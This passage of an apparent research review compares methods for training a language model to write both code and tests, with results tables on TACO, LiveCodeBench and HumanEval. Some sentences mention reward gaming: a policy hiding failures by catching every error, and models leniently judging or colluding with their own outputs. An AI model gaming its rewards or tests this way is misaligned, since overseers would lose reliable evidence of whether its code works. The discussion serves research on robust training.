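|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.36% / 28.56% | 24.87% / 42.65% | 18.67% / 43.01% |
| Fine-tuned on stored examples | 18.92% / 32.14% | 27.45% / 43.23% | 27.32% / 44.67% |
| TCS | 24.09% / 37.03% | 31.11% / 43.01% | 35.35% / 48.79% |

Before training with TCS, the model's own tests were a much worse guide than the reward model on TACO and about as good on LiveCodeBench. After training, they were clearly better on both. The reward model did not change, so the change in ranking suggests that the tests had become better at telling programs apart.

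The second stage, which taught the model to write counterexamples, seems to have improved its tests without noticeably reducing faults in its programs. When Xu and colleagues kept the first-stage reward throughout, a single attempt on TACO was correct 24.23% of the time, about the same as with both stages. When they also used the model's own tests to choose among programs that had passed a public test, accuracy rose by 0.87 points after first-stage training alone and by 3.14 points after both stages.

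### Training one role at a time

Xu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model in only one role. The code-only run had the same number of steps as TCS.

| 1.5B model | TACO, single attempt | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, single attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.63% | 5.78% | 14.38% | 22.00% |
| Code role only | 11.16% | 11.92% | 18.53% | 21.05% |
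| Test role only | 7.85% | 15.35% | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both roles (TCS) | 12.31% | 20.52% | 20.63% | 27.47% |

Training only to write tests, with no reward for programs, improved single-attempt accuracy by 2.22 points on TACO and 1.57 on LiveCodeBench. This is the study's most direct evidence that learning to write tests helps with code. However, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the response limit. These models reason at length before answering, so training on any task with a limit could teach them this. A control run on an unrelated task would show how much of the gain is specific to testing.

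Training both roles beat training only the code role by 1.15 and 2.10 points, even though TCS used part of each batch for tests. The differences are modest, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary across repeated training runs.

There is weaker evidence that learning to code improved the tests. After only the code role was trained, accuracy on TACO gained 0.76 points when programs were chosen by the model's own tests, compared with 4.71 points when the reward model chose from the same programs. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy with the model's own tests was lower than before training. Worse tests may not be the cause, because accuracy there also fell when the reward model chose, from 23.30% to 20.79%. Training may have made the programs less varied, leaving fewer tasks with a correct program to choose.

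Xu and colleagues then used tests from the model trained only in the test role to choose among TCS's programs. The choices were correct 18.79% of the time on TACO and 25.94% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.52% and 27.47% for TCS's own tests. The programs were the same, so the joint model's tests were better for this purpose. But the joint model had also trained on earlier programs by this same policy, which could explain its lead without any benefit from shared weights. Training a separate tester on the same buffer would settle this. The paper also lacks a comparison between TCS and two specialists, in which tests from the model trained only to test would be used to choose among programs from the model trained only to code.

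### Tests from CodeRM-8B

CodeRM-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned on tests written by a larger Llama model, so it comes from a different family than the Qwen-based TCS models. Selecting among the 7B TCS model's programs with CodeRM-8B's tests gave a correct program 23.67% of the time on TACO, slightly less often than picking at random (24.09%). On LiveCodeBench, it gave a correct program 41.70% of the time, more often than picking at random (37.03%) but well below the 48.79% achieved with the TCS model's own tests.

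This result doesn't show that testers from the policy's own family are better. Xu and colleagues point out that CodeRM-8B started from a weaker model, learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and never trained on the policy's mistakes. They also used its tests only to choose among finished programs, not to train a policy.

On LiveCodeBench, tests written by the 7B TCS model were better for choosing among programs from several stronger models than those models' own tests. Training one model to write both code and tests therefore doesn't limit its tests to catching its own mistakes.

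### A second task that pulled the policy away

Batjargal and Tomuro found that a second task can also harm a model's coding. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 basic Python problems, changing only an adapter with about 1% as many weights as the model. One run used GRPO alone, with a reward based on the share of the dataset's tests that a program passed. The other followed each round of GRPO with a second phase, which trained the same adapter by imitation to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. Neither run taught the model to write tests.

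The researchers measured how far each run had moved from the original model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If π is the trained model and π_0 the original, it is the average of

log(π(output) / π_0(output))

over outputs that the trained model writes. It is 0 if the two models give every output the same probability, and grows as the trained model comes to prefer outputs that were unlikely before.

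After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0024 with GRPO alone and 0.0822 with the added tasks, about 34 times as much. If the original model gave two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, a shift to 53.5% and 46.5% would have a KL divergence of about 0.0024, and a shift to 70% and 30% would have one of about 0.082. The run with the added tasks drifted further despite a stronger penalty for drift.

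At that point, the model trained with the added tasks solved 77.07% of attempts on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, compared with 79.63% for both the model trained with GRPO alone and the untrained model. The difference is about four problems, and each run used a single random seed, so it could be due to chance. The drift is clearer, since the average length of the programs used for training fell from 185 tokens to 95 with the added tasks but stayed near 180 with GRPO alone.

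The second phase didn't teach the model to repair programs. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end, although repair had twenty times the weight of comparison. When none of the model's own programs for a problem passed, it learned to imitate the dataset's solution, whose style may differ from its own. Some of the drift may therefore come from these examples rather than from combining two roles. The run with the added tasks also made more updates, and the researchers did not control for this.

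The dataset's tests set the reward in both runs, so the model could not gain by judging its own programs leniently. The experiment is therefore evidence of interference between tasks, not of collusion. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) describes a similar conflict between reasoning and tool use, which it traces to updates that pull the shared weights in different directions.

TCS had no penalty for drift, yet its programs improved on new problems, possibly because it trained both roles by reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. Batjargal and Tomuro's second phase instead used imitation, with single-letter answers for comparisons. Xu and colleagues report accuracy but not KL divergence, so TCS may have drifted as far as Batjargal and Tomuro's model without harm.

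### Separate adapters on a shared base

Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each role its own adapter on top of the same frozen model. *ACE* already does this for code. Its tester writes inputs without expected outputs and learns to prefer inputs on which some programs crash or run out of time and others don't. Such a test can't expose the `best = 0` fault, because that program returns a wrong answer without crashing. *ACE* therefore also runs the dataset's tests and trains the policy only on programs that pass at least 80% of them.

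This approach raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on CodeContests from 41.7% to 46.7%, but the paper doesn't compare separate adapters with a single one. It also warns that a policy could learn to hide failures by catching every error, which keeps a program from crashing even if its answers are wrong.

Huang and colleagues ran the missing comparison for their caption judge and also tested two versions in which the judge stayed frozen. The scores are averages over four benchmarks that test whether a model notices small mismatches between images and captions.

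| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.22 |
| All roles share all weights | 86.85 |
| Shared base, an adapter for each role | 86.41 |
| Frozen copy of the model as judge | 85.12 |
| Frozen outside model as judge | 86.07 |

Separate adapters kept almost 90% of the gain from full sharing, so most of the gain didn't depend on every role updating the same weights. This may not hold for code, but it suggests that designers can use separate adapters to reduce interference without losing much of the gain.

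A tester built as an adapter on the code writer's weights would also need little extra memory. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), a model that scores unfinished text uses the text generator's frozen weights and adds only about 1% as many trainable ones. The safety checker in *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reuses the generator's intermediate results as well as its weights, so both run in a single pass.

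### Sharing skills and sharing control of the reward

In TCS and in Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment, trusted tests set the reward for programs, so the results concern how skills that share weights can help or interfere with each other. Letting the model's own tests or judgments set its reward is a separate choice, and the evidence on it is also mixed.

In *ZeroCoder* and in the shared-weight baseline from *Code-A1*, the model's programs improved even though its own tests set the reward. However, both systems had safeguards. *ZeroCoder* rewarded tests for rejecting altered programs, and the *Code-A1* baseline checked tests against a reference solution.

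Judges of images and captions had no executed tests. Chen and Pan's shared judge lost much of its accuracy as the image generator trained. Huang and colleagues' judge also shared weights with the roles it rewarded, but its accuracy on a fixed set of captions rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. A likely reason is that each of their training examples starts from a caption known to be correct. The model changes one detail, which usually makes the caption wrong, and the rewards are based on that assumption. Chen and Pan's judge had no comparable source of right answers.

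A designer can also train one model to write both code and tests, then use its tests to reward a separate policy that has no control over them. Wang and colleagues did this with CURE's 4B model, whose tests they used to reward a 14B policy.
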